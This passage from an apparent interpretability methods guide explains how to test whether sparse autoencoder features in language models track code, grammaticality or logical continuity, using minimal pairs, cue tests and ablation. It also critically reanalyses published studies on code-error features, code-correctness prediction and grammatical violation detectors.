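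The usual way to make prose incoherent is to shuffle its sentences. *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?* (2021) reported that a large Transformer model could distinguish original from shuffled texts with 97.8% accuracy. This is weak evidence that a model registers when one particular sentence fails to follow. In *Is Incoherence Surprising?*, Beyer, Loáiciga and Schlangen (2021) tested both abilities using surprisal, the negative logarithm of a token's probability given the preceding tokens. When they shuffled whole five-sentence stories, GPT-2 gave the shuffled version a higher average surprisal in 86% of cases. When they shuffled only the first four sentences and measured the last one, its surprisal was higher after the shuffled context in 50% of cases, which is chance. They read the stories and found that the last sentence sometimes still made sense after the shuffled context.

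Shuffling is even less suitable for code. If `total = 0` moves below the loop in the earlier `mean` function, the code still parses but fails when it runs, because `total` has no value when the loop first uses it. If `total = total + v` moves above the line `for v in values:`, the indentation is wrong and the code does not parse. A feature that responds to either version might be responding to the undefined name or the syntax error.

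It is safer to swap in a valid but irrelevant statement, as in the sample item. *Evaluating Document Coherence Modelling* (2021) did something similar in prose, replacing a sentence in a Wikipedia or CNN article with a similar sentence from another document. A statement taken from another program usually needs its variables renamed. The line it replaces also can't be one that later lines depend on, so the last line is a safe choice.

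Changing even one word can have side effects. One of Kuo and Prat's sample lines loops over a list called `felines` and ends with the condition `if cat == "tiger"` in all four versions, so changing the loop variable from `cat` to `wheel` leaves `cat` undefined. This should not have affected the brain responses, because participants saw the line one word at a time and Kuo and Prat measured the responses just after the changed word. However, a feature value averaged over the whole line could reflect the undefined name.

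Some errors also have no counterpart in one of the other cells. Kuo and Prat could replace the keyword `in` with `within`, which is invalid, or with `under`, which is invalid and odd, but no replacement is odd and still valid. They wrote 20 more lines with changed variable names to fill the gap. For a test of features, it is simpler to use only errors that have a version in every cell, so that every comparison is within the same item.

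### Matching tokens, length and string probability

The continuous and discontinuous versions in the sample item contain different tokens, so a feature that fires on `sorted` would seem to detect a break in continuity. Adding a second opening, `def alphabetical(prices, names):`, fixes this, because `return sorted(names)` follows from it and `return sum(prices)` does not. The English version of this opening ends "and needs an alphabetical list". With both openings, each last step follows from the opening in half of the texts where it appears.

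Brackets can be balanced in the same way. If half of the items require a square bracket, as in `return prices[0]`, and have a round one in the broken version, while the other half do the reverse, neither bracket by itself indicates an error. Li and Kim instead control for token identity by subtracting from each activation vector the average of all vectors for the same token. That works only if the token occurs in both correct and broken texts. If `]` occurred only in broken texts, subtracting its average would remove the effect of the error along with that of the bracket.

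A last step may also seem to follow merely because it repeats an earlier word. Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, separated repetition from coherence in short Dutch stories. In one version, Megan eats a yellow pear but does not eat a green apple, and the next morning she "again" eats an apple. The story is incoherent, but "apple" has already occurred. Both Dutch-only and multilingual models assigned "apple" a lower surprisal here than in an equally incoherent version that had mentioned only pears. In the sample item, `prices` and `names` both occur in every opening, so neither last step repeats more than the other. Naming the function `total_price` would have made the repetition unequal.

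Texts within an item should have the same number of tokens, with corresponding words in the same positions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies this rule to prompts about subject-verb agreement, built from ten templates, 40 subject words and 20 distractor words, each singular or plural. Switching the subject between singular and plural changes which verb is correct. Switching the distractor leaves the correct verb the same, so it is a useful control for how much a measurement moves when a word changes but the property being tested does not. In the Python item, renaming `names` to `labels` in both lines would provide the same control.

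String probability is harder to match, because both errors and irrelevant steps usually make a text less probable. One way to match it is to choose well-formed items with rare content and broken items with common content until their average surprisals are equal. Li and Kim went further and ran a reversed test on their probes. Surprisal needs to be checked at the critical token as well as over the whole text, since two texts can have the same total surprisal with the unlikely token in different places.

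Valid but unusual code can also help separate grammaticality from string probability. `return +sum(prices)` gives the same number as `return sum(prices)`, but programmers hardly ever write the plus sign there. *Fixation-related potentials reveal that confusing program code elicits a late frontal positivity* compared "atoms of confusion", code patterns that confuse programmers but not the computer, with clean counterparts. These patterns could supply more examples, but their surprisal would have to be measured, because code that confuses programmers is not always improbable for a language model. If a feature changes as much at the harmless plus sign as at a wrong bracket of similar surprisal, string probability explains the result at least as well as grammaticality.

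### Where to read the feature

The most direct place to measure the feature's activation is the token where the versions diverge. When the versions differ in form, that token is the closing bracket in Python and "is" or "are" in English. When they differ in continuity, it is `sum` or `sorted` in Python and "adding" or "sorting" in English.

The response may come slightly later, so the following tokens are worth recording too. Beyer and colleagues also tested GPT-2 on 273 Winograd sentences, in which common sense determines what a pronoun refers to. They replaced the pronoun with the right or wrong noun phrase. The right version had lower surprisal in 53% of cases when they compared whole sentences, and in 59% when they compared only the words after the replacement. The difference is small for 273 sentences, but in the expected direction.

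An error may also be undetectable until later in the text. If `return sum(prices)` is missing its closing bracket, the end of the line is not yet an error, because Python allows a bracketed expression to continue on the next line. A wrong bracket is an error immediately, so replacements are easier to locate than deletions.

Li and Kim use the token just before the critical one as a control. If two texts are identical up to that point, the feature must have the same value in both. Any difference beyond rounding error means that the researcher has misaligned the texts or made a mistake in the code. When the openings differ, as with `total` and `alphabetical`, the feature may already have different values at the control token. Subtracting the control value from the value at the critical token then leaves the change between the two tokens.

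The control position also shows roughly how large a difference noise can produce. At that position, Li and Kim's probes scored between 2.62 percentage points below and 1.65 points above probes trained on shuffled labels. Li and Kim therefore counted a probe elsewhere as successful only if it passed a significance test and beat the shuffled-label probes by at least 5 points.

### Cue tests

A Python program and an English paragraph can't form a minimal pair because they differ in vocabulary, layout and punctuation. Any of these could explain a large difference in a feature's activation between the two. Cue tests separate the effect of punctuation from that of code by adding code punctuation to prose and removing it from programs.

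For the first kind of test, we insert brackets and indentation into ordinary prose, as in "The clerk (has) some [prices] and (some) names". For the second, we rewrite the program as pseudocode without symbols, such as "define total given prices and names, then return the sum of prices". *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability* includes Python code matched with broadly similar pseudocode.

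Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested candidate reasoning features by inserting tokens into unrelated text, and many of the features responded. For each feature, they inserted three of the tokens with the highest average activation, either at the start, spread throughout or in place of random words. They also inserted sequences of two or three tokens, and tokens together with the words that often precede them. The last method matters for a feature that fires on a bracket only after a function name, because a bracket alone would not activate it.

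Ma and colleagues measure the effect with Cohen's *d* and call it large from 0.8 upwards. For a feature that is normally off, *d* can be misleading. Suppose the feature is zero on all the original prose, and after the insertion it averages 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Then *d* is about 1.4, a large effect. But if the feature averages 8 on code, the inserted tokens have produced only 5% of its normal activation. The recovered share of the gap between prose and code is a better guide here:

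$$R = \frac{a_{\text{prose with cues}} - a_{\text{prose}}}{a_{\text{code}} - a_{\text{prose}}}$$

where each $a$ is a mean activation. A value of 0 means that the inserted cues have no effect, and a value of 1 means that they raise the activation to its level on code.

The number of inserted symbols affects *R*. If the researcher averages a feature's activation over all tokens and the prose has twice as many brackets as the code, *R* may be too high, so both texts should have the same density of brackets. Insertions also make prose less probable and often ungrammatical. Inserting the same number of dashes instead shows whether any disruption would have the same effect.

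Low activation on pseudocode is weaker evidence against the code explanation than high activation on bracketed prose, because pseudocode can't be run and so arguably isn't code. Programming languages that use mostly English words avoid this objection. For example, `ADD PRICE TO TOTAL` is a working statement in COBOL, an old business language, and contains no brackets or operators. But the model may have seen much less COBOL than Python, so low activation on COBOL would not rule out a feature for more familiar kinds of code.

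### A worked example

The table gives invented values for the mean activation of one candidate feature in each of the eight cells.

| | Well-formed, follows | Well-formed, does not follow | Rule broken, follows | Rule broken, does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 8.0 | 7.6 | 7.8 | 7.4 |
| English | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The main effect of a property is the average of the four cells that have it minus the average of the four that don't:

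- **Domain (Python minus English):** 7.7 − 0.5 = 7.2
- **Form (well-formed minus broken):** 4.175 − 4.025 = 0.15
- **Continuity (follows minus does not follow):** 4.225 − 3.975 = 0.25

Domain has by far the largest effect, almost 29 times that of continuity. The feature stays active on code with a syntax error and is nearly inactive on well-formed English, so grammaticality doesn't explain much of its activity either. The code explanation fits these eight cells very well.

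The researcher then runs the cue tests. Inserting brackets into well-formed, continuous prose raises the mean from 0.6 to 6.9, an increase of 6.3. The gap between the unmodified prose and the corresponding code is 7.4, so *R* is 6.3/7.4, or 85%. Symbol-free pseudocode has a mean of only 1.2.

These results form a smaller crossed design.

| | Without symbols | With symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 0.6 | 6.9 |
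| Program | 1.2 | 8.0 |

Adding symbols raises the mean by 6.3 in prose and by 6.8 in programs, an average of 6.55. Switching from prose to programs raises the mean by 0.6 without symbols and by 1.1 with them, an average of 0.85. Punctuation is therefore the better explanation, and most of the original domain effect of 7.2 came from the symbols in the Python texts. Some sensitivity to code may remain, but the 0.85 could also reflect other tokens, such as "return".

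### When the effect of one property depends on another

Main effects are averages, so they can misrepresent a feature. For example, a feature that detects Python syntax errors might have a value of 6 in both Python cells where a rule is broken and 0 in the other six cells. Its main effects would be 3 for domain and −3 for form. These values suggest that the feature responds partly to code and partly to violations in general, but it does not activate on valid code or ungrammatical English.

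Calculating the effect of form separately for each language reveals the error. The effect, well-formed minus broken, is −6 in Python and 0 in English. When one property's effect depends on another property, the two interact, and the size of the interaction is the difference between the two effects, here 6. The results therefore support only the narrower claim about Python syntax.

In the worked example, the effect of continuity is 0.4 in Python and 0.1 in English, so the interaction is 0.3. The feature is more sensitive to continuity in Python on this absolute scale, but less sensitive as a share of its activation, which drops by about 5% in Python and 18% in English. When a feature's average activation differs this much between Python and English, a small interaction is weak evidence of a difference in sensitivity.

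An interaction can also arise because feature activations can't go below zero. If a feature is off in all the English cells, an English error cannot lower it further, even if the error changes the underlying activation vector. Such a change would appear in the value the encoder computes before setting small entries to zero. But the feature's value is 0 with or without the error, so its effect on the rest of the model's computation is the same. The hidden change is therefore better evidence about the encoder direction than about the feature's activity.

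### Variation between items and testing many features

The means in the worked example could come from many items or from a few extreme ones. With 40 items, an average continuity effect of 0.25 could mean that every item has an effect of 0.25, or that one item has an effect of 10 and the other 39 have none. That one item might contain an unusual token that has nothing to do with continuity.

The eight texts of an item share most of their words, so they are not eight independent observations. A simple solution is to calculate each effect within every item and then look at how it varies across items. Suppose the continuity effect has a standard deviation of 1.0 across the 40 items. Its standard error is then 1.0/√40, or about 0.16, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.57. This interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with no continuity effect. If the domain effect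 has a standard deviation of 2.0, its interval is about 6.6 to 7.8, so it is clearly large.

Mixed-effects models estimate both an average effect and the variation around it. Takmaz and colleagues used them to compare surprisal with eye-tracking data, treating both the readers and the items as samples from larger populations. Kuo and Prat's models included variation between programmers but not between lines of code. An experiment on a single language model has no other participants to sample, so generalising depends mainly on the items. A thousand items from one template would give a narrow confidence interval, but the result might hold only for that template.

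Checking 100 candidate features for three main effects takes 300 tests. If none of the effects were real, a threshold of *p* < 0.05 would still produce about 15 false positives. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here giving 0.05/300, or about 0.00017. Hardy and Padó used a corrected threshold of 0.00025. Li and Kim used the Holm-Bonferroni method. With 300 tests, it compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/300, the next with 0.05/299 and so on, and stops at the first failure. This method gives the same protection against false positives as Bonferroni and misses fewer real effects.

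Correction for the final tests does not remove the luck involved in choosing the candidate features. If a feature ranked first because of a few unusual words, new texts that reuse those words would make it look good again. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses separate templates and words for selecting, validating and testing features. For code, the final test would likewise need new function names, kinds of statement and syntax errors.

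## Testing whether a feature tracks code

Whether a text is code affects the prediction of almost every token in it, including indentation and semicolons. Training should therefore favour some internal signal for code, which an SAE might recover as a single feature. If the code explanation is right, such a feature would fire on programs in any language, working or broken, but not on prose. Most published tests concern narrower features, such as those for code errors or a single programming language.

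### The code-error feature

In the best-known example, Templeton and colleagues (2024) looked for features of Claude 3 Sonnet that activate on programs. They gave the model a Python session that defined a function `add(left, right)` ending in `return left + rihgt`. Feature 1013764 in their roughly million-feature SAE fired almost continuously from the misspelt name onwards.

They then varied the text, and the feature also fired on the same mistake in C and in Scheme, whose nested round brackets make it look very different from Python. It did not fire on "turn rihgt" in an English request about walking directions. It did fire on `1 / 0` and on a function call to print a message −1 times, although neither contains a typo. The dataset texts that activated the feature included array overflows, false assertions such as `1==2`, attempts to add a string to an integer, and programs that exit with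 an error code. They concluded that the feature represents a broad variety of errors in code, but did not claim that it covers all of them. They suspect that many other features represent particular kinds of error.

They also clamped the feature, holding it at a chosen value while the model ran. With a correct version of `add` and the feature at three times its maximum, the model produced an error message about Python being unable to add two integers, instead of the answer. With the misspelt version and the feature at minus five times its maximum, the model gave the correct function's output. When they added a new input line to the end of that prompt, the model rewrote the function without the typo, though this result depended on the details of the prompt.

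The table compares these results with the possible explanations.

| Explanation | Relevant result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Code, valid or not | Off until the error appears | Excluded |
| Errors in Python only | Fires in C and Scheme | Excluded |
| Typos in any text | Off on "turn rihgt" | Unlikely, from one example |
| Violations of grammar | Fires on `1 / 0`, which parses | Excluded as a full account |
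| Breaks in continuity | Fires on `1 / 0` with no earlier step | Excluded as a full account |
| A fixed set of cue tokens | Fires on errors with few tokens in common | Unlikely |
| Improbable code | No test with valid but unusual code | Open |
| An error message coming next | Steering produces error messages | Open |

The last possibility matters because the English example differs from the Python one in two ways: it isn't code, and no interpreter is about to report a mistake. A typo in a code comment would be a closer control, since Python ignores comments. If the feature didn't fire on that typo but did fire on the same typo in a variable name, it would be responding to something about how the program behaves. Python runs the call with −1 without an error and prints nothing, which is some evidence against the error-message explanation, although the model may still have expected an error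 message.

These are single examples chosen by hand, so they can't be used to estimate the rate of misses or false alarms. They also include no missing colons or mismatched brackets, so they don't test whether the feature responds to syntax errors.

### A feature for functions that add

Templeton and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison on another feature, 697189, which fires on the names of functions that perform addition. Two versions of a program both define `foo`, which adds two numbers, and `goo`, which multiplies them. The feature fires in the version where a third function, `bar`, returns `foo(x, y)`, but not in the version where `bar` returns `goo(x, y)`.

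Both versions contain a plus sign and a multiplication sign, so neither sign can explain the difference. To respond in this way, the model has to connect `bar` to the function it calls and that function to its definition. Clamping the feature to five times its maximum also changed the model's answer about a different program, in which a function multiplies 1 by 2. The model said the output was 3 and explained that the function returns the sum.

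This is good evidence against the cue-token explanation for this feature, but it doesn't support the code explanation, since the feature is off for functions that multiply. The feature might track addition in programs or addition anywhere. Testing it on a sentence such as "The clerk combined the two bills into one total" would help to distinguish these, because the sentence describes addition without code.

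### Code and pseudocode

*An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, a single-author post on the forum LessWrong from 2026, compares Python code with matched pseudocode in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 9B. It uses 688 texts, grouped into 241 matched sets across seven categories. Each set expresses roughly the same content in two or three forms. For example, one Python set pairs `for i in range(10):` with "Loop through numbers zero to nine", and one arithmetic set contains "8-3", "Eight minus three" and "Three less than eight".

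For each form, the author looked for "specialist" features, which reach an activation of at least 5 on texts of that form and seldom do so on texts about other topics. Other forms of the same topic were not part of the comparison, so a feature that fired on both Python code and pseudocode could be a specialist for both. The author then measured the overlap between two lists of specialists, *A* and *B*, as

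$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of five features that share one feature score 1/9, or 0.11, and two that share two features score 2/8, or 0.25. The mean was 0.151 in GPT-2 Small and 0.181 in Gemma 2 9B. Of 19 pairs of forms, six shared no specialists in GPT-2 Small and seven shared none in Gemma.

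The author concludes that specialist features detect syntax, not meaning, where "syntax" means surface form, such as symbols or a particular wording. No Python set contrasts a valid line with an invalid one, so the result does not show whether these features track grammaticality.

The averages also provide less evidence about code than they appear to, because only one of the 19 values behind each average compares code with pseudocode. Six of the categories have three forms and give three pairs each, but Python has only two forms and gives one pair. Even if the overlap for that pair were low, the specialists for code might track code and treat pseudocode as prose, or they might track brackets and keywords.

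The author found a different pattern when comparing the values of all features together. On a scale where 1 means identical proportions, texts on the same topic in different forms had a similarity of 0.503 in GPT-2 Small, compared with 0.137 for texts on different topics. In Gemma, the figures were 0.825 and 0.695. Information about content may therefore lie mostly in features that aren't specialists. If so, most searches will tend to find features for notation, because they select the features that best separate code from other text.

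The author describes the work as an attempt to replicate known findings at a small scale, and reports moderate confidence in the method and in its application to other models. The author chose the activation threshold of 5 somewhat arbitrarily. In another test, with 24 Python completions, the activation of the Python specialists did not predict whether the model answered correctly.

### Predicting whether a program will be correct

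A feature could also track whether code does what the user asked. Tahimic and Cheng gave Gemma 2 2B short Python exercises from a benchmark called MBPP and counted a solution as correct if it passed all three tests. They read the features at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any of the solution. Their measure of success was the F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

where *P* is precision (specificity) and *R* is recall (sensitivity). The best feature for predicting failures scored 0.821, and the best feature for predicting successes scored 0.504. They infer that the model represents incorrect code as a detectable anomaly but has no corresponding representation of correct code.

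Most of that difference comes from how often the model failed. It solved only 29.9% of the problems, and a rule that labels every program incorrect gets a high F1 score on such data. All the reported rates fit a test set of 388 problems, of which the model failed 272 and solved 116, so the counts can be worked out.

| Rule | Problems flagged | Flagged correctly | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
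| Failure feature | 381 | 268 | 0.703 | 0.985 | 0.821 |
| Always "incorrect" | 388 | 272 | 0.701 | 1 | 0.824 |
| Success feature | 265 | 96 | 0.362 | 0.828 | 0.504 |
| Always "correct" | 388 | 116 | 0.299 | 1 | 0.460 |

The failure feature flags all but seven problems, and the model failed four of those seven. The feature's F1 score is slightly lower than that of the trivial rule, which ignores the feature. The success feature looks much worse, but its F1 score is 0.044 higher than that of its own trivial rule.

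AUROC has a chance level of 0.5 no matter how common failures are. For the failure feature, it is the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher feature value than a randomly chosen success. For the success feature, it is the probability that the success has the higher value. Both features had an AUROC of about 0.6, so they carry some information about the outcome, but not much, and there is little sign that one is more informative than the other.

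The same problem affects two further results. When Tahimic and Cheng raised the temperature, which makes the model's output more random, the F1 score of the failure feature rose from 0.821 to 0.986. But more random programs fail more often, and if 97.2% of them failed, always answering "incorrect" would also score 0.986. In the instruction-tuned version of the model, which solved 38.4% of the problems, the feature scored 0.772, only 0.01 more than always answering "incorrect" would score (0.762).

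### "None" and formatting tokens

To interpret the failure feature, Tahimic and Cheng looked at the ten output tokens it promotes most. Six are versions of "none" with different capitals or spacing, and a seventh is a Japanese word for "none". Tahimic and Cheng describe the feature as activating on anomalies such as null indicators. They also say the success feature activates on formatting, and therefore gives false positives on tidy but wrong programs.

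The tokens a feature promotes reflect its decoder direction and don't show what makes it fire. At the end of the prompt, there was also no program yet to be tidy or untidy. The failure feature may fire when the model is likely to write `None`, or on difficult problems for some other reason. Comparing equally difficult problems whose tests do and don't expect `None` would help separate these possibilities.

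The code explanation doesn't help here, because every prompt mixed English and Python in the same way.

### Steering towards correct code

For steering, Tahimic and Cheng used a different feature, number 11225 in layer 16, which was active more often before correct solutions. Adding its decoder direction fixed 11 of the programs that had been wrong (4.04%) and broke 17 of those that had been right (14.66%), so the model solved fewer problems with steering than without it.

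Some of the corrections were substantial. In one exercise, the model had to write a program that counts how often each character occurs in a string. Its original program gave every character a count of zero, but with steering it wrote one that counted correctly, even though the tokens the feature promotes most are spaces, tabs and comments. Steering also increased the share of attention on the test cases by 14.6 percentage points. The tests were the only Python statements in the prompt, so the feature may have increased attention to code in general.

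Steering with the feature for incorrect code failed completely. The model repeated the digit 8, and the tokens the feature promoted were mostly versions of "eight". A feature can therefore be active more often before failures and still have nothing to do with errors.

In a more drastic test, they changed every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that the model could no longer write along a feature's direction. For a direction *d* of length 1, written as a row, each matrix *W* becomes

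$$W_{\mathrm{new}} = W - W d^{\top} d$$

Removing the direction of feature 11225 broke 97 of the 116 programs that had been correct (83.6%). Removing the direction of a control feature, which did not differ between successes and failures, broke 22 (19.0%). The model often wrote only comments or nothing at all instead of working functions.

Tahimic and Cheng conclude that the direction is necessary for generating correct code. The result fits at least as well with the simpler explanation that the direction helps the model write Python of any quality. For instance, nearly every multi-line function would fail without the indentation that the feature promotes. One could check this with tasks that need a single unindented line, such as `print(sum([3, 4]))`, and with indented text that isn't code. The control feature came from layer 1, so a control from layer 16 with a similar activation would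 make a fairer comparison.

### Bugs in finished programs

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025) paired Java functions that already contained a bug with their repaired versions and ran both through GPT-2 Small and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. For each SAE feature, they calculated the average absolute difference in activation between the two versions, and they kept the features with the largest differences. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to label functions as buggy or repaired.

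The best F1 scores were 0.89 on 90 recent bugs from GitHub, 0.76 on 488 bugs from the Defects4J collection, and 0.67 on 162 artificial bugs. Half of the functions in each dataset are buggy, so always answering "buggy" gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.67. On the artificial bugs, the features therefore had no better an F1 score than always answering "buggy". The 0.89 is well above 0.67, but it was measured on only about 36 functions, the fifth held out for testing.

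The classifier combines many features, so its accuracy can't show that any one of them tracks bugs. The absolute difference also omits the direction of the change. A feature that rises by 2 in half of the repairs and falls by 2 in the other half gets the same score as one that always rises by 2, although only the second consistently distinguishes buggy from repaired code.

Melo and colleagues show a GPT-2 feature that is more active where a function joins the parts of a web address. The function has a bug that adds an extra slash when the database name is missing. But the repaired function joins strings in the same way, so high activation there could reflect string joining rather than the bug. Comparing the feature's values at the corresponding tokens in the two versions would be more informative.

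Repairs may also differ from bugs in length or style, and a classifier could use those differences to tell them apart. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) tried to remove such differences in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*. They worked with single directions in the full activations of four language models, without an SAE. The task was to pick the correct program from four candidates, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time.

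The accuracy of directions built from ordinary pairs of correct and incorrect programs depended heavily on the source of the pairs. On the BigCodeBench benchmark, one method picked the right program in 71% to 77% of cases, depending on the model, when the pairs came from other tasks in the same benchmark. With pairs from a set of tasks written by a language model, the same method succeeded in only 16% to 28% of cases. Averaging the activations over the program worked better on BigCodeBench, while reading them at the last token generally worked better on another benchmark, HumanEval.

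Ribeiro and colleagues then made small edits to correct programs, such as changing `a + b` to `a - b`, and kept the versions that failed their tests. On BigCodeBench, a direction built from these pairs accurately separated correct from incorrect programs in new pairs of the same kind, but this did not carry over to choosing between the benchmark's own candidates. Minimal pairs like these remove differences in style, but a direction that separates them may detect particular kinds of edit rather than errors in general. Tests of an error feature should therefore also include naturally occurring mistakes.

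### One programming language or many

A feature that fires on Python may track Python rather than code in general, so testing the code explanation requires several programming languages. Research on individual neurons suggests that both kinds exist. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) reports some neurons specialised for single languages, which it checks by ablation, and others that matter for generating code in all of them. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) found language-specific neurons in Llama 3.1 for most languages, but not for Java and C#, which are closely aligned with other languages. A supposed Java feature should therefore be tested on C# before it is labelled as one.

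Sharing also varies between models and between parts of a program. *What, Where, and How* (2026) compares seven constructs, such as loops and return statements, in Python and Rust. A DeepSeek model shared neurons between the two languages for all seven. A Qwen model did so for six, but its shared fraction was only 3.8% for function definitions, which begin with `def` in Python and `fn` in Rust. A feature might therefore look general when tested on loops but specific to Python when tested on the first line of a function.

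SAE features can have much narrower labels. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which presents a method for writing feature descriptions automatically, labels a feature in layer 12 of Gemma 2 9B as PHP code for hashing and verifying passwords with the bcrypt algorithm. This label combines a programming language, a task and the name of an algorithm. Testing the feature on three texts would begin to show which of these it responds to: a PHP program that sorts a list, a Python program that hashes passwords with another algorithm, and an English article about bcrypt.

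Features may match across programming languages because the programs share words. In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026) used SAE features to find versions of the same program in seven languages. They averaged each feature over the program's tokens and gave less weight to common features. With Gemma 2 9B, this method scored 0.464 and plain word matching scored 0.468, where a higher score means that the right programs rank nearer the top. Word matching is hard to beat here because the programs share variable and function names across languages. When Yang and colleagues matched mathematical statements between two formal notations that look very different, SAE features scored 0.898 and string matching scored 0.741. The features can therefore capture more than shared words. Renaming the variables and functions independently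 in each language could test whether they do so for code.

The clearest evidence that language and content are separate comes from interventions on whole internal states, not on SAE features. Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, model the state after a programming request as

$$Z \approx Z_0 + Z_F + Z_L + Z_S$$

where $Z_F$ depends on what the program computes, $Z_L$ on the programming language, $Z_S$ on the strategy (here loops or recursion) and $Z_0$ is common to all requests. If this is right, the difference between requests for a sum and for a product should be the same in every language. They measured such differences in some languages and added them to the state for a request in another, while preventing the model from looking back at the original instruction. The resulting programs had to pass six unit tests.

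Changes measured in other languages generally worked almost as well as those measured in the target language. Changing function and language together also worked, but changing all three parts at once was much harder. The main experiments used models and tasks that had done well in an earlier screening, and the requests had the same wording across languages, which probably helped.

None of this establishes a feature for code in general. In the experiments of Christensen and colleagues, such a feature would belong to $Z_0$, which cancels whenever they subtract one programming request from another. Yang and colleagues' weighting has a similar effect, because it gives zero weight to any feature that fires on every program. To find what all programs share, researchers need to compare programs with other texts, including structured ones such as railway timetables and JSON, a bracketed format for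 storing data. They should also keep a feature's values for each programming language separate, because a feature that averages 6 over five languages may have a value of 7.5 in four of them and 0 in the fifth.

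## Testing whether a feature tracks grammaticality

Researchers have tested the grammaticality explanation mostly on English sentences, and their results seem to conflict. A search for SAE features that detect grammatical errors mostly failed, but researchers using linear probes found a direction in the full activations that separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences across many rules.

### Sentence pairs that differ in grammar

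Both kinds of experiment use BLiMP, the benchmark of English minimal pairs. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) wrote templates for 67 grammatical contrasts and used a program to generate 1,000 pairs for each. One pair is "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla", where the second verb doesn't agree with its subject. Another is "The truck has clearly tipped over" and "The truck has ever tipped over", where the second sentence is ungrammatical because "ever" needs a suitable context, such as a negation or a question. Linguists call words like "ever" and "any" negative polarity items.

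A language model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability. GPT-2 did so for 81.5% of the pairs, and individual English speakers chose the intended sentence 88.6% of the time. When Warstadt and colleagues took the majority vote of 20 speakers on each pair, agreement rose to 96.4%. GPT-2's accuracy varied with the rule, from 99.6% on whether words like "themselves" match the noun they refer to, to 70.6% on "island effects", which are limits on where a question word can move from.

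The templates sometimes produce odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but both sentences in the pair are equally odd. Lack of variety is a bigger problem. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises BLiMP for low structural diversity, so a feature that does well on it may depend on a few sentence patterns.

A feature for a single word can also look like a feature for ungrammaticality. In the truck example, only the ungrammatical sentence contains "ever", so a feature for that word would activate only on that sentence. Adding the grammatical sentence "No truck has ever tipped over" would distinguish the two, because only the word feature would activate on it.

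### Switching off candidate violation features

Hardy and Padó looked for violation detectors in GPT-2 small, three Gemma 3 models and two Qwen3.5 models. They ranked features by a sensitivity score, which is high for features that are more active on the ungrammatical sentence of each pair. They then ablated the top-ranked features together, setting them to zero while the model processed the sentences. They measured how this changed each sentence's log-likelihood (the logarithm of its probability). For comparison, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen features.

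If the candidates detect violations and lower the probability of sentences that contain them, ablating them should meet three conditions:

- Effect: ungrammatical sentences become more probable, and more so than with the random features.
- Stability: the average log-likelihood of grammatical sentences changes by less than 0.05, and not significantly differently from the change with the random features.
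- Selectivity: ungrammatical sentences are affected more than grammatical ones.

The study applied these conditions to 13 grammatical phenomena. BLiMP groups the same material into 12, with no separate category for restrictions on which nouns a verb accepts. Testing the 13 phenomena in six models gives 78 combinations of model and phenomenon. For each condition, the table counts the combinations that met it in at least one of the four layers tested.

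| Condition | Met | Met with statistical support |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | 61 | 59 |
| Stability | 19 | 12 |
| Selectivity | 30 | 15 |
| All three in the same layer | 4 | 1 |

The only success in the bottom right was in GPT-2, and Hardy and Padó do not name the phenomenon. They also found no feature shared by all the phenomena. They conclude that the models contain information about violations but don't cleanly separate it from general information about the sentence.

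### Subject-verb agreement in GPT-2

The subject-verb agreement results show that ablation can affect ungrammatical sentences without revealing a feature that detects violations. These are the average log-likelihoods with 15 features ablated in layer 10 of GPT-2.

| | Candidate features | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| Change on ungrammatical sentences | +0.263 | −0.021 |
| Change on grammatical sentences | +0.229 | −0.022 |
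| Ungrammatical minus grammatical, after ablation | −0.121 | −0.153 |

The effect condition holds, since ungrammatical sentences became more probable and the random features made almost no difference. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the rise of 0.263 made ungrammatical sentences about 30% more probable, but a rise of 0.229 also made grammatical sentences about 26% more probable. The rise for grammatical sentences is more than four times the limit for stability, so most of the ablation's effect was unrelated to the agreement error.

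Selectivity also fails, although the ablation raised the log-likelihood of the ungrammatical sentences by 0.034 more than that of the grammatical ones. It fails because the formula requires the ungrammatical sentences to have the higher log-likelihood after ablation. Before ablation, their log-likelihood was about 0.15 lower, and the ablation closed about a fifth of that gap.

This formula makes selectivity too hard to meet for some phenomena and too easy for others. Ignoring statistical significance, eight of the 13 phenomena in GPT-2 satisfied it. Subtracting the effect of the ablation shows that in seven of those eight, the ungrammatical sentences already had the higher average log-likelihood. The ablation reversed the order only for filler-gap dependencies, which link a question word to the place in the sentence where it would otherwise stand, as in "Brett knew what many waiters find".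 Comparing the changes themselves, +0.594 for ungrammatical and +0.204 for grammatical sentences, would measure selectivity more directly, and filler-gap dependencies had the most selective result by that measure too.

The stability criterion is also flawed, because it can fail candidate features for changing grammatical sentences less than random features do. For irregular verb forms, such as "broken" in place of "broke", the candidates changed grammatical sentences by only 0.016, well within the limit, while the random features changed them by 0.029. The candidates failed because this difference was statistically significant.

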